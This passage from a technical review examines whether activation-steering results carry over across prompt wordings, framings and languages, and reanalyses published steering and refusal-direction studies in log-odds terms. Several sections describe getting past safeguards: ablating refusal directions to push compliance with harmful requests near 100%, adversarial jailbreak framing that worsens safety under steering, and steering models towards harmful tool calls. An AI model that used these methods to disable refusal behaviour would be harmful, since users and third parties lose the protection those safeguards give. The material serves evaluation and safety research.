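Steering seems to lose a third of its effect in wording A when measured in percentage points, but the slope is the same as in the base wording. This is the counterpart of metric invariance without scalar invariance. The researcher can say the vector works equally well in both wordings. The steered rates of 92% and 73% don't show that the model is more cautious in wording A, because the prompt may be easier to refuse when phrased that way.

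Wording B has the same unsteered refusal rate as the base wording but less than a third of the slope, so it fails at the metric step. Someone who tested the vector only in the base wording would expect 73% refusal in wording B, but the actual rate is 40%.

Steering makes refusal less likely in wording C, so this input is what researchers call anti-steerable, meaning that steering moves the behaviour the wrong way. A change in the sign of the effect is more serious than a change in its size and is best treated as a configural failure, because steering no longer moves refusal in the same direction across wordings.

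Comparing only the unsteered refusal rates would be misleading. Wording A would look different from the base wording, while B and C would look identical to it, even though B and C are the ones where the steering result doesn't hold.

### A weaker push or a weaker measure

The main weakness of this approach is that a flatter slope has two possible explanations. Let θ be the model's caution, and suppose steering raises it by δ for each unit of strength. With ν and λ for the prompt's intercept and loading on the log-odds scale,

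log-odds = ν + λ(θ + δα) = (ν + λθ) + λδ · α

The observed slope is λδ, the loading times the distance steering moves the construct. It fell from 2 to 0.6 in wording B. The rewording may have made the prompt a poorer measure of caution, with λ falling from 2 to 0.6 and δ staying at 1. Alternatively, the vector may move the model's caution less in this wording, with λ staying at 2 and δ falling from 1 to 0.3. Both explanations predict the same refusal rate at every steering strength, so collecting more answers to this prompt would not distinguish them.

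Testing several prompts together can help. The table gives the slopes for three prompts in the base wording and two invented sets of results for a rewording.

| Prompt | Base wording | Result if the push is weaker | Result if only prompt 1 has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

If every slope falls to 30% of its old value, the ratios between prompts stay the same, and a weaker push is a natural explanation. If only prompt 1's slope falls, its ratio to the others changes. If steering acts only through the construct, at least one loading must then have changed.

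Even then, the ratios don't show which prompt was altered. The push might have fallen to 30% while the loadings of prompts 2 and 3 more than tripled. That is less plausible, but ruling it out means assuming that some prompts' loadings didn't change, as a test for DIF assumes of its anchors. Ratios also can't detect a rewording that reduces every loading to 30%, because a weaker push would produce the same slopes.

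Testing many unsteered models on the prompts in both wordings can narrow this down. If the prompts discriminate between models equally well in each wording, a weaker push from steering becomes the better explanation. This assumes that a prompt responds to steering within one model in the same way as to differences between models.

### Does steering act through the construct?

The reasoning about ratios relies on steering affecting the answers only through the construct. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, prove what this assumption implies. If a treatment changes a set of items only by changing one underlying factor, then for any two items i and j,

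λᵢ × (effect on item j) = λⱼ × (effect on item i)

If a steering vector acts only through the factor that the prompts share, its effects are proportional to the prompts' loadings. A vector that has a strong effect on one prompt but none on another with a sizeable loading can't be acting only through that factor. Comparing products rather than ratios avoids dividing by a slope close to zero, which would make the ratios very unstable.

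A questionnaire can have a good factor structure and still fail this test. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to the five items of the Satisfaction with Life Scale, using answers from 12,135 people and records of deaths over the next four years. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, people who reported more satisfaction on four of the items had a lower risk of death, with risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The ratio for the fifth item, about wanting to change nothing in one's life, was 0.98. The test gave a chi-square of 57.25 with 4 degrees of freedom, far more than chance would explain. They conclude that the scale doesn't measure a single factor that accounts for the link with mortality, although it may still be useful.

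This version of the test needs estimates of the loadings from at least three items. A second version needs no loadings but requires at least three conditions, and it checks whether the effects on the items keep the same proportions from one condition to the next. For steering, strengths of 0, 1 and 2 may not be enough, because if each prompt responds linearly, doubling the strength doubles every effect and the proportions stay the same whatever the vector does. A different intervention, such as another vector or a system prompt with an instruction to be more cautious, would be a more informative third condition.

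Passing the test supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't show whether the factor that changed is the one the vector is named after, which is discussed later.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Research on this problem starts from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, a large study of individual inputs by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024). They built vectors for 40 datasets, each covering one trait or belief, such as a wish to avoid being shut down. Most questions ask the model to choose between two answers, labelled A and B. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they subtracted the logit (the model's raw score) of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the trait, which gives the log-odds of choosing the trait answer over the other. They measured steerability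 by fitting a line to these differences.

Steerability varied greatly between datasets and between inputs within a dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Random sampling can't explain these reversals, since the scores come directly from the model's output probabilities.

An average slope doesn't show this variation. Wording B's average of 0.6 could come from 100 questions that each have a slope of 0.6, in which case the vector is weak but dependable. It could also come from 65 questions with a slope of 2 and 35 with a slope of −2, in which case the vector is strong but moves those 35 in the wrong direction.

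However, the share of anti-steerable inputs is hard to interpret without the average slope. If a vector has no consistent effect on a trait, steering will by chance slightly increase the trait for about half of the inputs and slightly decrease it for the rest. A share near 50% in a dataset with an average slope near zero may therefore only mean that steering doesn't work on that dataset.

Part of the variation comes from the position of the answers. Language models often favour one answer letter, and such a preference ordinarily changes the intercept. Tan and colleagues found that the letter also changed the slope, so that some traits were easier to steer when the intended answer was A and others when it was B. This happened even though they had balanced the letters in the prompts used to build the vectors. For the yes-or-no questions, steerability also depended on whether "Yes" or "No" expressed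 the trait. These two features explained a large part of the variance in steerability in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

Such a bias can produce anti-steerable inputs. Suppose a vector adds 0.6 to the log-odds of the intended answer and 1 to the log-odds of A over B. The slope is 1.6 when the intended answer is A and −0.4 when it is B. A test set with equal numbers of each would have an average slope of 0.6, though half of its inputs would be anti-steerable. Reporting the two halves separately would reveal the cause, much as reassigning the letters did for Gao and colleagues.

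### Adding instructions for or against the behaviour

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector built in one prompt setting works in another. They varied the setting by adding an instruction to the system prompt or the user's message. For a dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, one instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans", and another was the opposite. In some tests, they put one instruction in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message.

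Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting tended to remain easy to steer in the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability in the original and new settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Because the instructions pull the behaviour in opposite directions, this is evidence of robustness, especially for Llama.

A rank correlation doesn't test whether the slopes are equal. If every slope halved, the correlation would be 1. On average, steerability was lower in the new settings, particularly for Qwen.

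These settings aren't paraphrases either. An instruction for or against the behaviour should change the unsteered answer, so a different intercept doesn't mean the test is flawed. It is more useful to check whether the slope stays the same when the intercept moves, as it does in wording A. Paraphrases might well preserve slopes better than these instructions do, but the study can't show that.

To compare vectors more directly, Tan and colleagues used relative steerability. Its numerator is the slope that a vector from one setting produces in another, and its denominator is the slope of a vector built in that other setting. Since both vectors face the same test prompts, the loading cancels:

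(λ · δ transferred) / (λ · δ built there) = δ transferred / δ built there

Comparing two steering vectors on test prompts with the same wording separates the vectors' effect on the construct from how well the prompts measure it, provided both vectors change the responses only through the construct. Because the comparison uses a single wording, it can't show whether the prompts measure the construct equally well in different wordings.

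Relative steerability tended to be lower when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two settings. The rank correlation was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, after Tan and colleagues excluded cases with a denominator too small to give a stable ratio. The relationship is weak but inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

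### Building the vector from different prompts

The prompts used to build the vector can also be worded differently. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing these prompts on 36 datasets of the same kind, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. The prompts differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer itself. The test questions kept the same format throughout, so the loadings should be the same for every vector, and differences in the average effect should reflect the push.

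For the same dataset, steering vectors built from different types of prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no prompt type clearly outperformed the others. Small samples don't explain the low similarities, because when Braun and colleagues rebuilt a vector from a new random sample of 200 or more prompts of the same type, the similarity was above 0.99.

Vectors can point in very different directions and still have the same effect. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.26 along a shared direction, and their remaining components are orthogonal. Their cosine is 0.26², or about 0.07. If only the shared direction affects the behaviour, they will steer it equally well. The similarities were also low because the researchers recorded activations at different positions. They recorded at the answer for prompts that already contained it, and just before the answer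 for the others, when the model is performing a different task. Vectors from the most similar prompt types had cosines of at least 0.61.

The averages again hide differences in how individual inputs respond to steering. Between 3% and 50% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the dataset. The longer account of this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares the seven types in more detail. Across datasets, the effects of many pairs of types correlated above 0.8. Across individual inputs, the correlations were much more mixed, and the effects of vectors built from five worked examples alone correlated negatively with those of many other types.

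A researcher can therefore expect the same traits to be steerable across prompt types, but can't count on steering to affect the same questions. Someone who has tested a vector on particular prompts should retest those prompts after rebuilding the vector another way, even if the average effect hasn't changed.

### Tests with actual paraphrases

The seven prompt types differ in much more than phrasing, and results with ordinary paraphrases are more encouraging. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses steering to change which tool, or outside program, a model calls, such as one that sends email. Each tool's vector is built from example requests, and rebuilding the vectors from paraphrased requests left steering almost unchanged in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

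Ambiguous or indirect requests, such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?", gave weaker vectors. They reduced steering more than they reduced the researchers' accuracy in reading the chosen tool from the activations, so a direction can still identify a choice when it has become less effective at changing it.

The test used only two or three requests per tool, and 30 trials for each combination of conditions. With 30 trials, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of more than five percentage points, so moderate losses could go unnoticed. The test also records only whether each call switched, so if steering usually succeeds by a wide margin, the slope can fall considerably before any calls fail to switch.

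Changing the context without rewording the requests had a larger effect in Llama. After the researchers added or removed five of the available tools, the original vectors still switched 18 to 20 of 20 sampled tool pairs in the two smaller models, but only 11 of 20 in Llama.

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, come closer to testing whether an effect carries over to new phrasings. They edited a model's stored activations so that it would write a different program from the one its prompt described, such as multiplying the digits of a number instead of adding them. In the main experiments, the prompts that supplied the edit and those that received it used exactly the same descriptions. When the descriptions were paraphrased, the edits mostly still worked, but less often. Averaging the edit over several phrasings seemed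 to reduce this drop.

Averaging edits across phrasings should help if each phrasing adds its own accidental component. Suppose each edit has a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 1 that comes from the phrasing. The cosine between one edit and the shared part is then 0.71. Averaging four such edits shrinks the unrelated part to 0.5 and raises the cosine to 0.89.

A harder test changed the wording, the programming language and the basic calculation together. Christensen and colleagues estimated edits such as "double the result" from some programs and applied them to others. These edits produced a correct program in 111 of 160 cases for RWKV7-13.3B and 48 of 160 for Gemma-4-31B. None of the control edits, including random ones, produced the intended calculation. Because all three features changed at once, the failures can't be attributed to wording alone.

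The failures also show how scoring can understate a steering effect. In 48 of the RWKV model's 49 failures, the program visibly contained the intended change but had another error. Steering had therefore almost always made the intended change, although the pass rate was only 69%. For refusal, the equivalent would be a steered answer that neither refuses nor complies, which a simple refusal rate would count as a failure to steer.

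### Personas in descriptions, dialogues and stories

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) varies both the text used to build a vector and the text used to test it, so its results can be checked for the proportional effects that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt describe. The researchers built vectors for an "evil" persona in OLMo-3-7B from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, then steered the model while it continued each kind of text. A judge model scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Without steering, the average scores were between 1.3 and 1.9. The table shows how many points each vector added.

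| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every vector raised the score on every kind of text, including kinds it was not built from, although the effect of the vector built from dialogues on stories could be due to chance. On dialogues, the vector built from stories had the largest effect.

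However, the slopes differ widely. All three vectors had their largest effects on dialogues and their smallest on stories, so an increase of 20 points in dialogues is not evidence of stronger steering than an increase of 9 points in descriptions.

If all the vectors shift the same tendency, each by its own amount, and each kind of text reflects that tendency to its own degree, every effect should be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Multiplying the row total by the column total and dividing by the grand total gives an estimate of each product. For the description vector tested on dialogues, the estimate is 39.4 × 65.8 / 109.7 = 23.6, close to the published 21.5. All nine estimates are within 2.2 points of the published effects.

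The pattern fits a single tendency that shows up with different strength in the three kinds of text, but this check would miss moderate departures from it. If each effect was measured on the 200 answers of the standard test set, its standard error is between 1.3 and 2.5 points even if the answers are fully independent. Each kind of text also had its own version of the scoring instructions, so differences in how the judge scored the answers may partly explain the larger effects on dialogues.

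### Signs that a vector will work

Activations measured before steering can help predict how well it will work. Braun and colleagues compared the activation difference for each pair of training examples with the final vector, which is the average of those differences. Where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and fewer inputs were anti-steerable. Steering also worked better where the two sets of activations overlapped less along the vector.

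Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance in set 1 + total variance in set 2)

where μ is the average difference between the two sets, and therefore the steering vector. It correlated with the steering slope at 0.76, which corresponds to 58% of the variance. The correlation was 0.74 after they removed differences between datasets, so the ratio does more than identify datasets that are easy to steer.

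To look for a reason, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known feature direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the average difference recovered that direction. This suggests that a flat slope may often come from a vector poorly aligned with the feature, which would make δ small, rather than from test prompts with low loadings. They stress that their results are correlations. Part of the relationship may also be arithmetic, because a larger average difference raises the ratio and also gives a longer vector, which steers more strongly unless the researcher rescales it.

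Both studies predict how well vectors work on held-out questions from the same datasets. It is unclear whether these measures can also predict which paraphrases will weaken steering. A researcher could easily test this by computing the ratio separately for each wording.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for anti-steerable inputs, based on a small part of the steering vector. This part lies along directions in which small changes to the vector have large effects on the output. It made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but its effects varied erratically between inputs. Removing it left a vector that had a cosine of at least 0.974 with the original in typical settings and almost the same effect on the first word of an answer. Over whole answers, however, the new vector outperformed the original in all 25 conditions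 tested.

Cosine similarity is a poor test of whether two vectors are interchangeable. Braun and colleagues found that vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 had similar average effects, while Azizi and colleagues found that nearly identical vectors had different effects. The only way to tell whether two vectors are interchangeable is to steer the model with each one and score the kind of answer that matters.

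Azizi and colleagues also report that steering with the removed part alone moved 53% to 100% of inputs in the wrong direction. This range may not be comparable with the earlier rates of anti-steerable inputs. Their published formula takes the steered model's probability of a target word and subtracts its probability of an opposing word. If they did not then subtract the same difference for the unsteered model, the formula counts some inputs as anti-steered even though steering helped. In wording B, for example, steering raises the log-odds of refusal from −1 to −0.4. The slope is positive, but refusal is still the less likely outcome, so the formula would count this case as anti-steered. Comparisons of anti-steerable rates have to use one definition, based on the change from the unsteered answer.

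### Steering under adversarial framing

The distinction between intercept and slope matters most when steering looks safe on ordinary prompts but unsafe in another framing. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) steered four models to answer harmless requests that they wrongly refused. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests, so that the models would keep refusing those. It then tested the models on harmful requests, both in their ordinary form and with added text designed to get past their safeguards.

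Four of the five steering methods made every model more willing to answer harmless requests, including requests from a second dataset. On ordinary harmful requests, most changes in safety were small and not statistically significant. With the adversarial text, nearly every method made every model less safe. The table shows the share of safe answers before and after steering with difference in means, and the change in log-odds, calculated by treating the published scores as proportions.

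| Model | Ordinary form | Change in log-odds | Adversarial framing | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% → 93% | −0.9 | 55% → 27% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% → 87% | −1.0 | 92% → 77% | −1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% → 86% | −0.2 | 60% → 44% | −0.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% → 96% | +0.7 | 60% → 44% | −0.6 |

Steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety by four points in the ordinary form and 28 points under adversarial framing, but the two effects are similar in log-odds. As in wording A, much of the difference in points comes from the intercept, because the adversarial text had already lowered safety to 55% before steering. The two slopes are also close in the other Llama model. In Qwen and Gemma, the framing seems to change the effect of steering itself, and in Gemma the sign of the effect reverses.

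The estimates for the ordinary form are rough because most of these rates are close to the maximum. Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength that best increased answers to harmless requests without increasing answers to ordinary harmful ones. That choice favours a small effect on ordinary harmful requests but does not limit the effect under adversarial framing.

Their explanation is based on Qwen's activations. Adding the adversarial text moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model answer harmless requests also affects harmful requests disguised by that text. This is compatible with either a lower intercept or a different slope.

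The 28-point loss is equally dangerous under either explanation, but ordinary tests could have predicted it only if the slope is the same in both framings. In that case, a researcher can take the change in log-odds that steering causes on ordinary requests and add it to the unsteered log-odds under adversarial framing. For Llama-3.1-8B, this predicts that steering will lower safety from 55% to 33%, not far from the actual 27%. For the smaller Llama model, it predicts 80%, and the actual figure was 77%. For Qwen and Gemma, it predicts 56% and 76%, but both fell to 44%. Researchers would have had to steer those two models under the adversarial framing to learn the size of the loss.

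## Testing steering and refusal directions across languages

Researchers who test steering across languages can also choose which language to build the vector from. For example, they can build a refusal direction from Swahili prompts and apply it to English ones, or the reverse. As with phrasings and framings, the evidence on whether results hold across languages is only indirect.

### The transfer matrix

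The researcher estimates a direction in each language (the source), applies it to prompts in every language (the target), and records the effects in a transfer matrix. The diagonal holds the effect of each direction on prompts in its source language. The table gives an invented example, with effects in log-odds of refusal.

| Direction from | Tested in English | Tested in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 1.0 |
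| Swahili | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The English direction seems to lose half its effect in Swahili if you read along the top row, but the last column shows that it still works better there than the Swahili direction does. The column is the fairer test of transfer because it compares both directions on the same Swahili prompts, so the loadings cancel, as they do in relative steerability. The row mixes the push from the direction with the way the prompts respond. Here both directions lose half their effect in Swahili, so the cause is probably something about Swahili prompts in general.

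Researchers can add a refusal direction to a model's activations, which should raise refusal, or remove it by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, which should lower refusal. Removal is all or nothing, so researchers can compare refusal before and after it but can't measure how refusal changes with steering strength.

### Fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages and tested models from four families on 572 harmful requests per language. Removing the refusal direction built from English prompts greatly increased compliance in the other languages. In three of the models, removing a direction built from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to about 90% or more in nearly every language. They conclude that refusal directions are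 interchangeable among "safety-aligned" languages, meaning languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports similar transfer between English and Chinese in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words.

The results are good evidence that the directions push refusal the same way in each language, but weaker evidence that the push is equally strong, because most of the rates end up close to the maximum. Wang and colleagues chose among candidate directions using the log-odds that an answer would begin with a typical refusal word. This score could have helped because it has no ceiling. Each language needs its own list of refusal words, so changes in the score would be easier to compare across languages than its levels.

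The exception was Yoruba, in which the models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests before steering. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is hard to induce in a language without safety alignment. But compliance fell by 30 percentage points in Yoruba, far more than in any other language, because Gemma's compliance in the others started below 8%.

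### Three scales, two rankings

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have far less digital text than most of the original languages. The table shows compliance with harmful requests before and after adding the English direction. The last three columns measure the same change in different ways.

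| Target | Before | After | Fall in points | Share of compliance removed | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 23 | 96% | 3.4 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 47 | 53% | 2.4 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 49 | 53% | 2.7 |

The direction has its smallest effect in Belarusian when measured in percentage points, but its largest effect there by either of the other measures. Ivanova calls the effect dramatic in Belarusian and only partial in the other two languages, which fits the last two columns but not the percentage-point column.

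Which column to use depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more requests the model will refuse, while log-odds are better for comparing the strength of the push. Even in log-odds, the ranking is uncertain. The 1% for Belarusian is about six answers out of 572, so sampling error alone gives its fall in log-odds a range of roughly 2.6 to 4.3, which includes the Tajik figure.

Comparing changes in log-odds also requires an assumption about how the prompts are distributed. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the refusal rate is the share of prompts that fall on the refusal side of a threshold. The same push then changes the log-odds by the same amount in both languages only if the prompts in each language are spread around the threshold in a similar way, close to the S-shaped curve.

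"Compliance" here means any answer that isn't a refusal. Before steering, 24% of the Belarusian answers counted as compliance, but only 16% counted as successful attacks. Some of the apparent compliance in Bashkir and Tajik may be confused or irrelevant text, as it was in the tests of African languages. The scoring rule could greatly affect measured transfer between languages. In Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, a version of Llama 8B with its refusal direction removed gave harmful answers to 75% of harmful requests in English but only 26% in German. This test counted only harmful answers, so some of the other German answers may have been neither refusals nor harmful.

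### Measuring against the remaining room

Ivanova also removed each language's direction and tested the model in all four languages. To allow for the high starting rates in Bashkir and Tajik, she divided each rise in compliance by the largest rise possible:

headroom effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A value of 1 means compliance reached 100%, and 0 means no change. The table gives compliance after removal, with the headroom effect in brackets. I calculated some of the effects from her published rates.

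| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

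Ivanova concludes that transfer depends on how well the model is aligned in the source language. She says directions from English and Belarusian transfer broadly, while those from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any language. Her matrix supports the claim about English and Belarusian better than the one about Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian and raised it from 5% to 33% in English, changes far too large to be chance. The Tajik direction transfers, though more weakly than the English one. It appears to have no effect only in Bashkir and Tajik, where compliance had little room to rise.

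The headroom effect is least reliable in those two languages. A change of one percentage point in the rate moves the effect by 0.13 in Tajik but only 0.01 in English, so a small error in the Tajik rate causes a large error in the effect. The value of 0.13 for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir comes from a rise of 1.6 points, which is well within sampling error.

Negative values are also hard to compare across languages, because the scale always stops at 1 but its lower limit depends on the language. The lowest possible value is −7.3 in Bashkir and −0.05 in English. The −1.30 for Bashkir's own direction is a fall in compliance of about 16 points, which would have been only −0.21 in Belarusian. The fall is still too large to be chance, and removing the direction should have raised compliance, so the result does not fit Ivanova's description of the direction as too weak or noisy to have a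 reliable effect.

The formula can also give the same score to changes that differ greatly in log-odds. Closing half the gap to 100% takes a change of 3.0 in log-odds from a starting rate of 5%, but only 0.7 from 92%. A simple remedy is to publish the starting and final rates for every cell, as Ivanova does, so that readers can compute whichever measure they need.

The Bashkir direction may work badly for reasons other than poor alignment. Wang and colleagues built each direction only from harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse in that language. If the replication kept this filter, few Bashkir prompts may have qualified. A direction averaged over a few dozen prompts is noisier than one averaged over 128. A researcher could test this by building an English direction from equally few prompts. Translation quality may also contribute, since Ivanova was least able to verify the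 Bashkir translations. With one model and four source languages, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Recognising harm without refusing

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish the two in three models and 23 languages. They built one harmfulness direction v from ten languages that are common on the web and gave every prompt a score:

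s = h · v

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. The score measures how far the activation lies towards the harmful side.

On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten common languages and 43.9% in six rare ones. The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the rare languages. The AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, was above 0.85 in most languages. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but fail to refuse.

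They also found that scores were lower in the rare languages, so fewer harmful prompts reached the range in which the models refuse. In item-response terms, this resembles a higher difficulty with the same discrimination, but a high AUC doesn't show that the discrimination stayed the same. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the AUC unchanged, and so does halving every score, which brings the scores of harmful and harmless prompts closer together.

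The refusal rates offer another test. If only the threshold had moved, the log-odds of refusal would fall by the same amount for harmful and harmless requests. The table compares English with Swahili, and its last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | English | 97.9% | 2.0% | 7.7 |
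| Gemma-2-9B | Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 92.7% | 0.4% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 1.1 |

Gemma refuses both harmful and harmless requests less often in Swahili, and most of the gap between the two rates remains, which is fairly close to a simple shift. Qwen refuses fewer harmful requests but more harmless ones, and most of the gap disappears. That looks more like a weaker loading, meaning that refusal depends less on whether the request is harmful. Llama's gap also shrinks, but its harmless rates are based on only two and four refusals out of 500.

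Scoring errors explain part of Qwen's pattern. A human check of 600 answers in the rare languages found that the judge had labelled about 7% of non-refusals as refusals and missed about 10% of refusals. Correcting Qwen's Swahili rates for these average errors gives about 19% and 3%, which widens the gap to about 2.2, still far below the 7.7 in English.

Aziz and colleagues then added the harmfulness direction at increasing strengths. Refusal of harmful requests recovered in the rare languages, but it took a higher strength to reach its peak. Either a shifted threshold or a flatter response would produce this result. The shape of the curve could help distinguish them, as with the harder and flatter wordings earlier. However, the published curves average several languages, and averaging steep curves with different thresholds produces a flatter one, so this test needs a separate curve for each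 language.

They also trained a classifier on the activations, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language, and used it to choose whether to add or remove the direction for each prompt. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed, which better calibration might fix. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had flagged but the model still did not refuse after steering, so moving the classifier's threshold can't fix them. Qwen did worst in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but 52% of all harmful requests were flagged, steered and still not refused. The evidence points mainly to a shifted threshold in Gemma, and to both a shift and a weaker response in Qwen.

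The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the scores might have separated them from harmful prompts by topic or vocabulary. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) repeated this kind of test with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC dropped by an average of 0.003 in English and 0.276 in low-resource languages. At least in Qwen, much of the apparent recognition of harm may have come from surface features typical of harmful requests.

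Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured something closer to a loading. They took the difference between average harmful and safe activations in English and in each of four African languages, and calculated how much of the English difference remained:

retained share = (d English · d target) / (d English · d English)

A share of 100% means that harmful and safe prompts in the other language lie as far apart along the English direction as English prompts do. The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 published combinations of model and language, and 27% in the other, Swahili in Llama. Unlike the AUC, the share shrinks if the scores are compressed, so it can reveal a weaker signal that the AUC misses.

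But compression can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Several of the shares were negative, including those for Amharic in Llama and Qwen2.5, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance for Amharic, with harmful prompts scoring higher. The two studies used different prompts, layers and reference directions, any of which could explain the conflict. Running both measures on the same activations would be an easy way to find out.

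### Harmful tool calls

A model may refuse a request in words and still call a tool that carries it out. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) built directions associated with harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood. They did this in five languages and tested all 25 combinations of source and target language. To build the directions, they weighted the activations for each request by how often the model's answers to it contained a harmful call, rather than simply contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the rate of harmful calls when steering towards them.

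| Model | Direction from the same language | Direction from another language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +59.4 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +24.3 | +13.8 |

The full steering effect transferred across languages in Qwen, but only part of it did in Llama. When Bonás and colleagues steered Llama away from harmful calls, a direction from the same language lowered the rate of those calls by 44.4 points, and one from another language lowered it by 20.0. The effect also transferred in a third model, Ministral-3-8B, but it was only about 6 points.

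Qwen's apparently perfect transfer may partly reflect a ceiling effect. The Spanish direction raised its rate on Portuguese prompts by 87.4 points, so the steered rate was at least 87%, which left little room to measure a stronger effect. The result for each combination is also imprecise because it rests on 40 scenarios, many of them closely related.

The differences between models also depend on steering strength. Bonás and colleagues chose a strength for each model that preserved its ordinary tool use: 8 for Qwen, 4 for Llama and 1 for Ministral. Dividing each model's effect by its strength gives 6 or 7 points per unit of strength for all three. This comparison is rough because the effect may not grow linearly with strength, but it suggests that Ministral's effect was small mainly because the researchers steered it less strongly.

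They also combined the five languages into one direction and applied it to Arabic, which they had not used to build or tune it. Harmful calls by Llama fell by 22 points. This is encouraging for languages with no examples to build a direction from, although the Arabic test had only 11 scenarios.

### Metaphors and idioms

Figurative language is a harder case because idioms and metaphors differ so much between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages, then had four models continue plain image captions. When they steered with a direction from another language, the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4% over 408 comparisons.

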